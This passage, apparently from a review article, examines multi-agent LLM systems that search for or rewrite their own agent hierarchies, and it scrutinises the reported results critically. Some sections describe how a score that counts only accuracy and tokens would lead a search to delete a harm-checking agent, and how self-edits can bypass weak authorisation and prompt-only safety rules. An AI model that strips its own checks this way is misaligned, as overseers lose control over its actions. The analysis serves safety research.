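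An automatic reviewer based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored three of InfiHelper's papers 5, 5 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean is 5.7, though Yu and colleagues give it as 6.0 in their text. Four papers from a rival system, AI-Researcher, averaged 4.75, and single papers from two other systems received 6 and 4. Yu and colleagues chose which papers to compare, and the samples are too small to rank the systems. Yu and colleagues also write that human reviewers at leading IEEE engineering conferences recognised the work, but they name no conference and quote no review.

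InfiHelper's papers, reproduced in the appendix, have problems that the scores don't reflect. One proposes a method for routing delivery vehicles that accounts for both traffic and carbon emissions. According to its abstract, the method reduces emissions. But the paper's own statistics show that it produced on average 25.81 kg more CO₂ than ordinary shortest-path routing, and that journeys took 12.2 minutes longer. The reviewer still gave the paper a score of 5.

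The paper that scored 7 proposes making image classifiers harder to fool with slightly altered pictures by smoothing the network's calculations by different amounts in its early, middle and late layers. In the paper's ablation, smoothing only the early layers gave an accuracy of 79.42%, and the full method gave 79.43%. The headline accuracy of 80.47% came from a run with a higher learning rate, which controls how fast a network changes during training. That was the highest value in the run, which finished at 77.36%, but the paper compares it with the final values of older methods.

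In the same paper, several sentences break off after a number, where a percent sign should follow. In LaTeX, the typesetting language that InfiHelper uses, a percent sign hides the rest of its line unless the writer marks it as text, which probably explains the gaps. InfiHelper's judge agent has instructions not to read PDF files, so if it checked only the LaTeX source, the sentences would have looked complete.

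### A simpler successor

Five of the eight researchers later published a second system with the same name. *InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the layers of agents and the shared files but describes no self-restructuring. The system needs no training, has three levels, and runs only one agent at a time so that the files stay consistent.

This time the researchers did run an ablation, but it tested the files. The system had to read 80 academic papers, summarise each one and rate its relevance. The researchers counted a paper as covered if its summary contained at least one statement based on its content, and didn't grade the summaries further. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, the system covered all 80 papers in every run, and with a much smaller open model it averaged 67.1. When they replaced the files with a compressed history in the agent's context, the averages fell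 to 27.7, 21.1 and 3.2 respectively.

Claude Code, running the same Claude model, averaged 29.1, close to the 27.7 that InfiAgent scored without its files. The files therefore seem to account for most of the gain, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the layers helped by themselves. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that each extra layer adds delay, and that if a subagent writes something false to a file and no check catches it, later agents may rely on it.

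In the released software, people define the hierarchy in configuration files, which list each agent's level, tools and instructions. PyPI describes two ready-made versions. The one for scientific research has three levels of agents, and the one for general office work has a single agent with one subagent.

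## How can software search for a good arrangement of agents?

The InfiAgent papers don't specify how a system should choose a new arrangement of agents. Other researchers treat that choice as a search problem. Before anyone uses the system, a program tries many arrangements on sample tasks and keeps the one with the best results.

### The parts of a search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, divide such a program into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The algorithm both proposes candidates and selects among them, so it is clearer to count four parts:

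- The **space** is the set of arrangements that the program can represent. If it contains only the possible links between four given agents, the search can't add a fifth.
- The **proposal method** produces new candidates, either at random or by having a language model write them.
- The **score** is a number for each candidate, such as the share of sample tasks it completes correctly.
- The **selection rule** determines which earlier candidates the search builds on and which one it returns at the end.

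There are usually far too many possible arrangements to test them all. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way links, each of which can be present or absent, so there are 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ topologies. Four agents have 4,096, of which 543 are DAGs, and ten agents have more than 10²⁷. Different instructions, models and tools multiply these numbers. Scoring one candidate can require running it on a hundred tasks, so most searches test only a few dozen candidates.

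*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* describes the usual procedure as *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) "sample-evaluate-iterate". In outline, it looks like this:

```
archive = starting arrangements and their scores

repeat 20 times:
    parent    = select(archive)
    candidate = propose(parent, archive)
    score     = average result on the sample tasks
    add candidate and score to archive

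return the candidate with the highest score
```

The winner's score is probably somewhat too high, because the top scorer among 20 candidates often did well partly by luck. Researchers therefore keep a second set of tasks, the test set, to measure the final result.

### From graphs to code

GPTSwarm (Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) searches over the links of a graph. Each node is a model with a particular prompt, and each link carries text from one node to another. *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTSwarm as learning the probabilities of the links with policy gradients, a form of learning by trial and reward. Such a method generally samples a graph, runs it, and raises the probability of the links in successful graphs. Suppose a link has probability *p*, and graphs score 0.6 on average with it and 0.4 without it. The expected score is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which grows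 as *p* grows, so the method increases *p*.

A plain graph can't easily express a condition, such as calling a second checker only if the first finds an error. Hu, Lu and Clune avoided this limit by searching over programs. In their method, which later papers usually call ADAS, a "meta-agent" writes other agents as Python code. Python can express any computation, so in theory the search space contains every combination of prompts, tools and links. The meta-agent only has to write one function, which takes a task and returns an answer.

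ADAS starts with an archive of agents that people designed. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for another agent, implements it, and revises it twice to make sure it is new. The program then tests the agent on sample tasks. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the next round begins.

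The archive also keeps weak designs, which can be useful later. In a 25-round search on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, three ideas for giving an agent better feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. They didn't score highly at first, but the best agent combined them. A rule that kept only the top design might have lost all three. But *AFlow* points out that the meta-agent has to read an ever longer list of complete programs, much of it irrelevant to the next change.

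### One round of AFlow

AFlow arranges complete candidate workflows in a tree, with modified versions of each workflow branching below it. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which divides the search between promising branches and less explored ones.

AFlow also narrows the search space by keeping the model and its settings fixed and changing only the prompts and the code that connects the steps. It can use ready-made steps called operators, such as one that takes a vote among several answers. Most steps are single model calls, so AFlow mostly arranges model calls rather than full agents that run their own loops.

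The paper includes the log of a search on MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. Round 5 produced a better workflow than any earlier round.

The program first selects a workflow to modify. It considers the three best so far and the original one, and picks workflow *i* with probability:

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here *n* is the number of workflows being considered, *sᵢ* is the score of workflow *i*, and *s_max* is the highest score. The first term gives every workflow an equal chance, and the second gives higher-scoring workflows a greater chance. The first three workflows in the log scored 48.7%, 52.4% and 52.8%. If the choice were among these three, with λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores in percentage points, their chances would be about 14%, 40% and 45%. The paper's appendix swaps the values of λ and α, which would make the chances more even,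 at about 25%, 37% and 39%.

In round 5, the program selected the third workflow, which writes and runs Python code, turns the output into an answer, and votes among several solutions. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the workflow's code and prompts, examples of its mistakes, and a list of earlier changes to it with their results. The model then added a step that writes a detailed solution, and changed the vote to compare solutions from different approaches.

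Next, the program ran the new workflow five times on the sample problems, with GPT-4o-mini as its model. The average score was 55.1%, compared with 52.8% for its parent. All the scores in the log are multiples of 1/595, which fits 119 problems run five times each. If so, the new workflow gave 328 correct answers out of 595 and its parent gave 314.

Finally, the program recorded the change as a success, so that Claude could consider it if the program selected the same parent again. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the three best workflows stay the same for five rounds.

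Small gains like this one are hard to interpret. Starting from the second workflow, Claude made three changes with essentially the same description, each adding a vote among several solutions. The resulting workflows scored 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%. Their code or prompts may have differed, but the spread is more than twice the gain in round 5. At least three other candidates scored zero, probably because their code didn't run. Even so, AFlow's search found a workflow for MATH that clearly beat the model alone on the test set.

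### A different arrangement for each question

AFlow returns one workflow for a whole collection of tasks, so an easy question goes through the same steps as a hard one. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposed MaAS, a system that learns to choose an arrangement for each question.

MaAS has a "supernet" of four layers, each of which can contain any of a set of operators, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between agents. A small neural network, the controller, reads the question and rates the operators for the first layer. It selects operators from the highest-rated down until their ratings total more than 0.3, then moves to the next layer. One operator, the exit, ends the process early. For two easy questions, the controller selected the exit at the second layer, with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47.

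The training objective rewards correct answers and penalises cost:

maximise the average of U(G; q, a) − λ · C(G; q)

*G* is the arrangement, *q* the question, *a* the correct answer, *U* the performance and *C* the number of tokens used. For each training question, the program samples four arrangements and raises the probability of those that do well. Zhang and colleagues set λ between 0.001 and 0.01 and measure token use as a share of the four arrangements' total, so token use mainly matters when two arrangements are equally accurate. A language model also writes criticism of the operators and revises their prompts and internal structure.

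Zhang and colleagues compared the costs of three methods on MATH, all with GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | Cost of search | Time for search | Cost of running on the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | $7.02 | 129 min | $0.93 | 47.88% |
| AFlow | $22.50 | 184 min | $1.66 | 51.28% |
| MaAS | $3.38 | 53 min | $0.42 | 51.82% |

MaAS and AFlow are about equally accurate, so they differ mainly in cost. Search costs also depend on the task. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), a paper by outside users of AFlow, reports that one search of up to 20 rounds cost about $44.

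### Evolving configurations

When software searches over code, many of the programs it generates don't run. *EvoMAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches over configurations instead. A configuration lists each agent's model, prompt and tools, and specifies the links between agents as a directed acyclic graph. Fixed software then turns the configuration into a running system. On five benchmarks, between 96.8% and 98.9% of EvoMAS's systems ran successfully. On one of these, a collection of software bugs called SWE-Bench-Lite, MAS-GPT was also tested. It is a model trained to write whole multi-agent programs, and only 1.2% of its systems ran.

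For each new task, EvoMAS picks a few configurations from a pool and improves them over several steps. It proposes new candidates by mutation or crossover. A mutation changes one kind of component, such as the prompts or the links. A crossover takes the topology from one parent configuration and mixes the prompts, models and tools of both parents. A language model makes these changes after reading a record of how the parents performed. The best configuration then joins the pool, and a summary of what worked goes into a memory for later tasks. *FlowScout* (2026), which generates workflows for a particular field, similarly uses records of past tasks to guide its search over graphs of model calls and tool calls.

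EvoMAS thus continues to search while it is in use, and it can't rely on correct answers for its score. It uses a judge agent instead:

R = judge's rating − β · (T + 1000L)

*T* is the number of tokens in a run and *L* is the time in seconds, so one second counts as much as 1,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people have checked, EvoMAS fixed 63.8% when the score relied on the judge and 66.9% when it used the correct results. The judge's errors therefore lowered the share fixed by about three percentage points.

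EvoMAS's starting pool contains designs by people, and much of its performance seems to come from this good starting material. On BBEH-Mini, a set of 460 difficult reasoning questions, EvoMAS scored 33.5% after five steps of evolution from an empty pool. With the usual pool, it scored 44.4% after one step, 49.1% after three and 47.6% after five, so more evolution doesn't always help.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the gains come from better structure, not just more computation. In one test on SWE-Bench-Verified, EvoMAS fixed 42.7% of the bugs using 29 million tokens. A single agent that repeated its work until it had also used 29 million tokens fixed 33.6%, and choosing the best of ten attempts raised this to 37.8% but used 40 million. This is good evidence that repetition alone doesn't explain the result. But EvoMAS also changed prompts and reused lessons from earlier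 tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topology. On the main group of reasoning tasks, only 21.3% of mutations changed the topology, while 50.6% changed prompts.

### Do these methods learn structure?

Other methods train a neural network to generate a new topology for each question. A second network ranks the candidate topologies without running them. Yu, Li and colleagues looked at how these methods work and found three problems.

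Yu, Li and colleagues had teams of agents attempt 50 training tasks per benchmark, using six fixed topologies for each task: a chain, a star, a fully connected graph and three random graphs. They then trained a network to sort the successful topologies into a limited number of codes. The network used at most six codes, whether it had 8 or 64 available. The researchers conclude that the useful designs form a "short list", but their data contained only six topologies, so the network had little chance of finding more.

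Their comparison with fixed topologies is better evidence. In seven settings, the best fixed topology (a chain, a star or a fully connected graph) came within 1.4 percentage points of every generated topology they measured. On MATH, the fully connected graph beat all of the generated ones. Most of these tests used 200 questions and a single run, so a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. The results show no clear benefit from generating topologies, but they don't rule out a small one.

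The choice among the fixed topologies still matters. Accuracy differed by up to 4.3 points, though some of that may be chance, and the chain used 2.9 times as many tokens on MATH as the fully connected graph. The best topology also varied by benchmark, and the chain scored highest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

Yu, Li and colleagues found that topologies with fewer links tended to use more tokens, with a correlation of about −0.4 between links and tokens. They suggest that agents write longer answers when they receive less from others. Many designers penalise the number of links because they assume that fewer messages mean fewer tokens, but if this explanation is right, removing links would tend to increase the bill. The pattern may not hold for large teams, where every extra link gives some agent more text to read.

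**A ranking that ignores the links.** The network that ranks candidates usually works by message passing. It represents each agent's role as a list of numbers, *x*, and repeatedly replaces each list with a weighted average of the agent's own list and those of the agents linked to it. If all agents have the same role, they all start with the same list, and the average is:

w₁x + w₂x + … + wₖx = x, since the weights add up to 1

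The links determine which lists enter the average, but the result is always *x*, so the network gives every topology the same score. Yu, Li and colleagues say that teams with identical roles are the default in published benchmarks, and they used such teams in six of their seven settings. They are wrong to add that summing the lists instead of averaging them causes the same problem, because an agent with three incoming links would get a larger total than an agent with one. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which used weighted averages.

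Yu, Li and colleagues also tested the ranking directly by giving different rankers the same candidates. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the message-passing ranker's choices used 1,711 tokens per question, compared with 1,249 for random choices and 927 for a ranker trained on measured token use. Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. They attribute the extra tokens to the penalty on links. By their own argument, though, the network's estimate of the number of links should also be the same for every candidate, so it is unclear why its choices used more tokens than random ones.

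Codebook Agent selects from a stored list of up to 16 topologies, or arrangements of agents. One small network picks five likely candidates for the question, and another estimates each candidate's accuracy and token use directly from its links. This takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 301 to 396 milliseconds for the methods that generate a topology step by step. Codebook Agent averaged 84.6% on six benchmarks, and the best rival averaged 83.0%.

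If agents have identical roles and the ranker works by averaging, the ranker can't learn which structure is better. Any improvement must come from something else, such as the topologies the first network tends to generate or the use of more agents. AFlow and EvoMAS don't have this problem, because they run their candidates and the links between agents affect the results. But these searches also change prompts, so a higher score doesn't show that they found a better structure.

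In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They ran AFlow's search 1,701 times on 26 kinds of logic puzzle, with GPT-5.4 proposing the changes and smaller models solving the puzzles. An ordinary search discards over 95% of the designs it tests, but the researchers kept all 28,568 working designs and looked for features that predicted high scores. They then checked these features on searches they had set aside, using only the puzzles whose scores were predictable enough.

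Workflows in which agents took turns adding to a shared document typically scored 13.5 percentage points higher than those without one. Workflows that began with agents working separately and then combined their answers in a single step scored 4.5 points lower. But workflows with longer prompts also scored 11.8 points higher, a difference about as large as that for the shared document. Structure and wording therefore both seem to matter on these puzzles. The comparisons aren't controlled experiments, since the workflows differed in other ways too. For example, those with a shared document cost about twice as much to run as those that used debate.

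### What the score leaves out

Hu, Lu and Clune note that a score could include cost, speed or safety, but their own search optimises only performance, as does AFlow. MaAS, EvoMAS and Codebook Agent also subtract a cost from the score. None of the five has a separate term for safety. Hu, Lu and Clune ran the generated code in isolated environments and inspected it by hand, but these precautions don't change an agent's score.

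Nothing in the search protects parts of a workflow whose effects the score doesn't measure. Suppose the score measures only accuracy, and the workflow includes an agent that checks requests for harm, but all the sample tasks are harmless mathematics problems. The check never affects an answer, so accuracy is 80% with or without it, and the search keeps or removes it by chance.

A penalty for token use makes the search likely to remove the check. Codebook Agent's score subtracts a tenth of relative token use. If the check accounts for a tenth of the tokens and the score before the penalty is 0.80 either way, the workflow scores 0.80 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.70 with the check and 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.71 without it, so the search would select the version without the check.

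The result would change if one sample task in twenty were a harmful request and the score counted a refusal as correct. If only the version with the check refused, its accuracy would be 81% and the other version's 76%, which would more than make up for the extra tokens. But the score would then favour keeping the check only for the kinds of harm included in the sample tasks.

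## How does a hierarchy reorganise itself while in use?

Most of the searches described so far end before anyone uses the system. Other systems go on changing their hierarchy while they work, and the changes last for different lengths of time:

- A lead agent can create subagents for the task in hand and discard them when the task ends.
- A system can attempt a task in several rounds, and change its agents' roles and links between one round and the next.
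- A system can keep a change, or a lesson drawn from it, for later tasks.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* separates changes made during a task from changes made between tasks. A system that discards its new subagents or resets its links after each task starts every task from the same arrangement. The pruning and merging that InfiAgent proposes would instead carry over to later tasks.

### From a finished run to a changed system

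Shao and colleagues write the change from one version of a system to the next as a single update rule. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, break such a rule into steps. In a simplified form of their notation, with *A*ₜ for the system at step *t*, the loop is:

1. **Run.** The system works on a task and leaves a trace τₜ.
2. **Collect feedback.** Tests, judges or the environment return feedback *f*ₜ on the run.
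3. **Propose.** A proposal mechanism turns the system, the trace and the feedback into a set of possible changes Δₜ.
4. **Select.** A selection rule picks one change δₜ from the set, or none.
5. **Commit.** The system applies the change: Aₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, δₜ). If the rule picked none, Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ.

The system selects changes using a usefulness score *û*(δ), which estimates how much a change δ would help, and an authorisation condition *c*(δ), which sets the evidence of safety and permission needed before the system may commit the change. In the conference system, a proposal to let the venue planner skip the checker has a high *û* because it would save time. If *c* requires a person to approve the removal of any check, the link between the planner and the checker stays until someone approves, however high *û* is.

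Chen and colleagues argue that "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion", where promotion means giving something learned in one episode a more lasting or more powerful role. A general rule drawn from success on one task may fail on others. They add that a change that meets *c* complies only with the controls in *c*, which may omit some of what users need. Permission to store something also differs from permission to act on it. For example, a travel agent might be allowed to remember that a customer likes a certain hotel, but not to book it on that basis.

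### Three changes to a five-agent graph

An invented example shows what a commit does to a topology. The conference system now has a translator as well as its lead agent, two planners and checker:

```
lead agent         → venue planner, programme planner, translator
venue planner      → checker
programme planner  → checker
```

In the first round, the checker rejects the programme because two talks overlap. The trace shows that the programme planner was inviting speakers, editing abstracts and drawing up the timetable all at once. The system splits it into two agents:

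```
lead agent         → venue planner, speaker planner, timetable planner, translator
venue planner      → checker
speaker planner    → checker
timetable planner  → checker
```

In the second round, the translator contributes nothing, because every speaker has written in English. The system removes it together with its link:

```
lead agent         → venue planner, speaker planner, timetable planner
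venue planner      → checker
speaker planner    → checker
timetable planner  → checker
```

In the third round, the timetable puts 200 people in a room for 80. The venue planner knew the size of the room, but the timetable planner never saw it. The system adds a link between them:

```
lead agent         → venue planner, speaker planner, timetable planner
venue planner      → timetable planner, checker
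speaker planner    → checker
timetable planner  → checker
```

The graph again has five agents, but only three of them were there at the start, and five of its seven links are new. It is still a DAG, but a link from the timetable planner back to the venue planner, to ask for a bigger room, would create a cycle.

If the system returns to the first graph for the next conference, it has changed for only one task, but the change lasts if it saves the last graph or a note such as "plan speakers and timetable separately". The note may be bad advice for a small workshop, and removing the translator would be a mistake for a conference with speakers from ten countries.

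### Subagents made for one task

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, describe a lead agent that can do only two things: delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. To delegate, it writes a specification with four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

A subagent's specification consists of its instruction (*I*), the context it receives (*C*), its tools (*T*) and the model it runs on (*M*). The software builds the subagent from this specification, runs it for at most 50 steps and returns a result, any files and any errors. Another model summarises what the subagent did. The lead agent can delegate up to ten times per task. Subagents can't delegate, so the hierarchy has only two levels.

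One test question asked how many of the twelve zodiac figures in a 2015 museum exhibition have a visible hand. The lead agent guessed some catalogue numbers, and the first subagent reported that they belonged to unrelated works. The lead agent then told the second subagent to avoid those numbers. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake figure's hands were inside its sleeves, and the lead agent included this in the sixth subagent's context. The system gave the right answer, 11, after ten attempts, at a cost of $3.06.

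Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and images, on 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and on 100 software bugs from SWE-Bench-Verified. With Gemini-3-Flash as both lead agent and subagents, it solved 80.0% of the questions, 52.9% of the command-line tasks and 82.0% of the bugs. The best rival system using the same model solved 66.1%, 34.3% and 64.0%. AOrchestra's advantage was less consistent when the subagents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. It then solved 31.4% of the command-line tasks, against 30.0% for Mini-SWE, a simple programming agent, and 76% of the bugs, against 84% for Mini-SWE.

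AOrchestra's gains on GAIA are expensive. It cost $0.79 per task with Gemini-3-Flash, while a single agent cost $0.07 and solved 49.1% of the questions. When given three attempts at each question, the single agent answered 66.1% correctly at least once, still fewer than AOrchestra. But three attempts would cost only about $0.21, and Ruan and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the full $0.79 per task.

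An ablation on 50 GAIA questions varied only the context that subagents received. The paper reports average scores of 96% when the lead agent chose the context, 86% with no context and 84% with the full context. However, its results by difficulty level imply 46, 42 and 42 correct answers, which don't match those averages. If those counts are right, letting the lead agent choose the context would have produced four more correct answers, which is encouraging but could be chance.

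In *MAS-Gate*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with AOrchestra, which they ran with other models. AOrchestra averaged 33.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 29.4% for a single model reasoning step by step. On VitaBench, where an agent has to use many tools over a long exchange, AOrchestra scored 9.2%, while the single model scored 29.2%.

AOrchestra discards its subagents, but one variant makes a lasting change to the lead agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads records of earlier runs and rewrites the instructions over five rounds, mainly to make the lead agent choose cheaper models where they suffice. The new instructions then apply to every later task. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, and the cost per task fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

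### Changes between rounds

In *TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents attempts the same task up to ten times. The team starts with a planner, a searcher, a calculator, a verifier and a reflector. These agents run on a small model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-pro, acts as controller.

In each round, the agents do their work and report. A judge agent scores each agent's contribution between 0 and 1 and gives a reason. The controller then writes feedback on the agent's mistakes and a plan for the next round, and the software adds these to the agent's context.

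After every second round, if the answer still scores too low, the controller may also change the topology. It reads the task, the graph and the recent scores, and follows a written procedure:

- It lists the evidence that the task still lacks.
- It marks agents that scored below 0.2 for possible removal.
- It proposes a new agent for any missing evidence that no agent is looking for.
- It considers splitting an agent that has more than two separate goals.
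- It changes the links so that each piece of evidence has a path to the agent that writes the final answer.

One update can replace at most two agents and change at most four links, and the team can't exceed 20 agents. The topology changes less often than the feedback so that agents have time to adapt to new sources before their sources change again. Xu and colleagues found that this schedule worked better on a set of finance questions than more frequent updates or a fixed topology.

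One of these questions asked whether the software company Workday reports gross or net customer retention. The controller first replaced the calculator, which had nothing to calculate, with a researcher. It then replaced the searcher with a second researcher and linked a researcher to the verifier. The researchers kept citing secondary sources, so the controller replaced one of them with an agent that searched company filings, and later added another that searched only annual and quarterly reports. That last agent found the answer. TacoMAS clears its memory between tasks, so on a similar question it would start with the calculator again.

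Xu and colleagues compared TacoMAS with about 20 other systems. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks and the median number of topology updates, which comes from a breakdown by question type.

| Benchmark | Best rival | TacoMAS | Median topology updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance questions | 53.9% | 76.7% | 1 for easy questions, 10 for hard ones |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 68.8% | 74.5% | 0 to 4 |
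| PlanCraft (crafting plans in Minecraft) | 81.2% | 88.7% | 0 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 65.1% | 82.4% | 0 or 1 |

The average gain is 13.3 percentage points, but it isn't clear how much comes from restructuring. At least half of the PlanCraft tasks ended without a topology update, so repeated attempts and the controller's feedback probably explain much of the gain there. The controller is also a stronger model than the one used by the rival systems. The update count for hard finance questions is also odd, because ten rounds with an update after every second round allow only five updates, unless the controller requested extra ones, which its output format permits.

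TacoMAS stops when its answer scores high enough, and the grading prompt printed in the paper uses a checklist of criteria. The benchmarks also use checklists for scoring, but Xu and colleagues don't say whether they are the same ones. If they are, the system could keep trying until its answer met the benchmark's own criteria. The paper charts the number of model calls but doesn't report how many tokens the system uses or how much it costs to run.

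Xu and colleagues also argue mathematically that the team moves towards a stable and effective arrangement. Their argument assumes that each topology change is more likely than not to raise the best result the team could achieve, but this assumption is the main claim a sceptic would want them to show.

Results from Lin and colleagues give reason to doubt that assumption. After each agent in a running system finished, an "editor" model could retry it, add a note to its output, rerun an earlier agent, guide a later one, insert a new subtask or do nothing. The editor could intervene only once per run. The system averaged 44.6% on six benchmarks without an editor, and about 34% when GPT-5.4-Mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash edited with only a prompt to guide it. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on pairs of runs with and without an edit, the average was 47.9%. Telling a capable model that it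 may edit a running system is evidently not enough to make its edits useful, at least with the prompts tested.

A system can guard against bad edits by comparing the old and new results before it accepts an edit, so that it can keep the old answer if necessary. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "blind commit" for adopting a change without considering what happens when it runs. A new link between agents can do harm even when the sending agent is honest, because the receiver may replace its own correct conclusion with the sender's wrong one.

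Their method, SPLICE, runs the original workflow first and then adds one link. It considers only links from an earlier agent to a later one in the running order, so it can't create a cycle. It reruns the receiver and the agents that depend on it, and a trained model examines what changed along the way. SPLICE adopts the new answer if this margin is positive:

p(better) × (1 − r) − p(worse) × r

Here *r* is the predicted score of the original answer. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of an improvement and a 20% chance of a worse answer. If *r* is 0.4, the margin is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.22, and SPLICE takes the new answer. If *r* is 0.8, the margin is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.06, and SPLICE keeps the original. Compared with the fixed workflow, SPLICE scored 8.0% higher on web tasks and an average of 5.7% higher on four other benchmarks, at 1.25 to 1.44 times the cost.

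### Lessons kept for later tasks

*MANTA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a "playbook", a text document about which arrangements suit which tasks. It contains standing principles, advice on choosing a topology, and lessons from experience.

For each new task, a model called the planner reads the playbook and returns a compact plan, such as a star of three agents with one as verifier. Fixed code expands the plan into a full topology, assigns the roles, and sets which messages each agent can see. It also checks that the roles are valid, that no agents are attached in a circle, and that there are at most five agents. If the plan is invalid, the code uses a simple default arrangement.

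After the agents' first attempt, an auditor checks how they worked for signs of trouble, such as two agents performing the same action or an answer that nobody checked. If it finds a serious problem, the planner can propose one repair of up to three operations, which can expand the team to at most ten agents. The code tries the repair on a copy of the topology and rejects it if the result is invalid. The agents then make a final attempt. Their first answer remains a candidate, so a worse answer produced after a bad repair doesn't automatically replace it.

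When a task involves a lot of searching, the code applies a different repair without input from the planner. It replaces the whole team with the agent that has searched the most. This was the most common operation in the tests, at 68 of 162, while only 15 added a single agent to a group.

After every 12 runs, a model called the reflector rewrites the playbook's lessons. These lessons are the part of MANTA that lasts, because the next planner reads them before it designs a team. The reflector is told only whether the auditor found problems and whether the agents agreed with enough confidence, not whether the answer was correct. Runs that passed both checks were correct 85.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for all runs, so about one in seven of the runs treated as good examples in the playbook had a wrong answer.

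One lesson recommends using a voting team instead of a single agent for reasoning without tools, because the auditor flagged no problems in any of the 35 voting-team runs but flagged some in all six single-agent runs. However, the auditor can flag a task for lacking a separate verification step, and a single agent never has one, so the lesson may partly reflect the auditor's own rules.

Huang and colleagues tested every method with Gemma 4 31B on 30 questions from each of five benchmarks, running each question three times. MANTA averaged 74.0%, compared with 68.2% for ADAS and 59.3% for a single agent. Much of MANTA's lead comes from BrowseComp, a set of hard web searches, where it scored 76.7% and the next-best method scored 64.4%. MANTA also came first on PlanCraft. Other systems beat it on the remaining three benchmarks, including WorkBench, where it scored 43.3% and ADAS scored 66.7%.

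MANTA used about 78,000 tokens per run, compared with 22,000 for a single agent. Huang and colleagues describe MANTA as using the fewest tokens of the multi-agent systems, which is true only if search is counted. They attribute 248,000 tokens of search to each ADAS run, but the workflow that ADAS found then needed only 28,000. Someone with thousands of similar tasks would run the search once and might use fewer tokens overall with ADAS.

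The ablations used 30 tasks from each of four benchmarks:

| Version of MANTA | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.7% | 100,315 |
| Fixed starting topology | 57.5% | 112,040 |
| No repairs | 60.8% | 72,105 |
| Playbook without updates | 67.5% | 102,620 |
| No playbook | 66.7% | 78,356 |

Most of MANTA's improvement comes from choosing a topology for each task and repairing it. Adding the playbook solved about six more of the 120 tasks and used 28% more tokens, so the evidence is weakest for the part of MANTA that makes a lasting change. In a separate test, a playbook learned on PlanCraft raised the WorkBench score from 43.3% to 50.0%, a gain of two questions out of 30, but a playbook learned on WorkBench made no difference on PlanCraft.

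Only 60.9% of the 151 repairs reduced the number of problems the auditor found, while 17.9% left it the same and 21.2% increased it. Another test counted a task as solved if any attempt so far had succeeded, so extra attempts could raise the score but never lower it. The higher scores with more repairs may therefore not mean that the repairs helped.

### Who approves the changes

No person approves individual changes in any of these systems. People set the limits in advance, and models and code do the rest.

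| System | What proposes a change | What approves it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | The lead agent | No separate check | The lead agent's two actions, the available tools and models, and the limits on attempts and steps |
| TacoMAS | The controller | Code limits the number of edits | The agent that gives the final answer, and the cap of 20 agents |
| SPLICE | A small trained model | A second trained model, after a trial | The agents and all existing links |
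| MANTA | The planner, or fixed code for search tasks | Code checks that the topology is valid | The models, the permitted operations and the limits on team size |

Some hierarchies can reorganise without an agent first suggesting a change. *Proxifield* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds its links in every round by a fixed rule, sending each agent's proposal to the agents for which it is most relevant. No lead agent or extra model call chooses the links. *Topological Coherence for Self-evolving Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which screens changes to agents, handoffs and memory together so that they all still match one map of the task.

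The four systems in the table have only weak versions of the general loop's authorisation condition, *c*. AOrchestra checks almost nothing beyond its limits, and TacoMAS and MANTA mainly check size and structure. SPLICE examines the effect of a change, but only on the quality of the answer. A topology that has lost its only safety checker can still be a valid DAG with fewer than ten agents, and would pass the size and structure checks.

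Some fixed parts are better protected than others. In MANTA, code enforces the limit on team size, so no model output can override it. In TacoMAS, the rule against deleting the final agent appears in the controller's prompt, and Xu and colleagues don't describe any code that enforces it. MANTA's playbook begins with the principle that exactly one agent may carry out actions such as payments and deletions. The reflector is instructed to keep this section but may refine its wording, and Huang and colleagues describe no check that the meaning stays the same.

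## Do hierarchies and self-reorganisation improve results?

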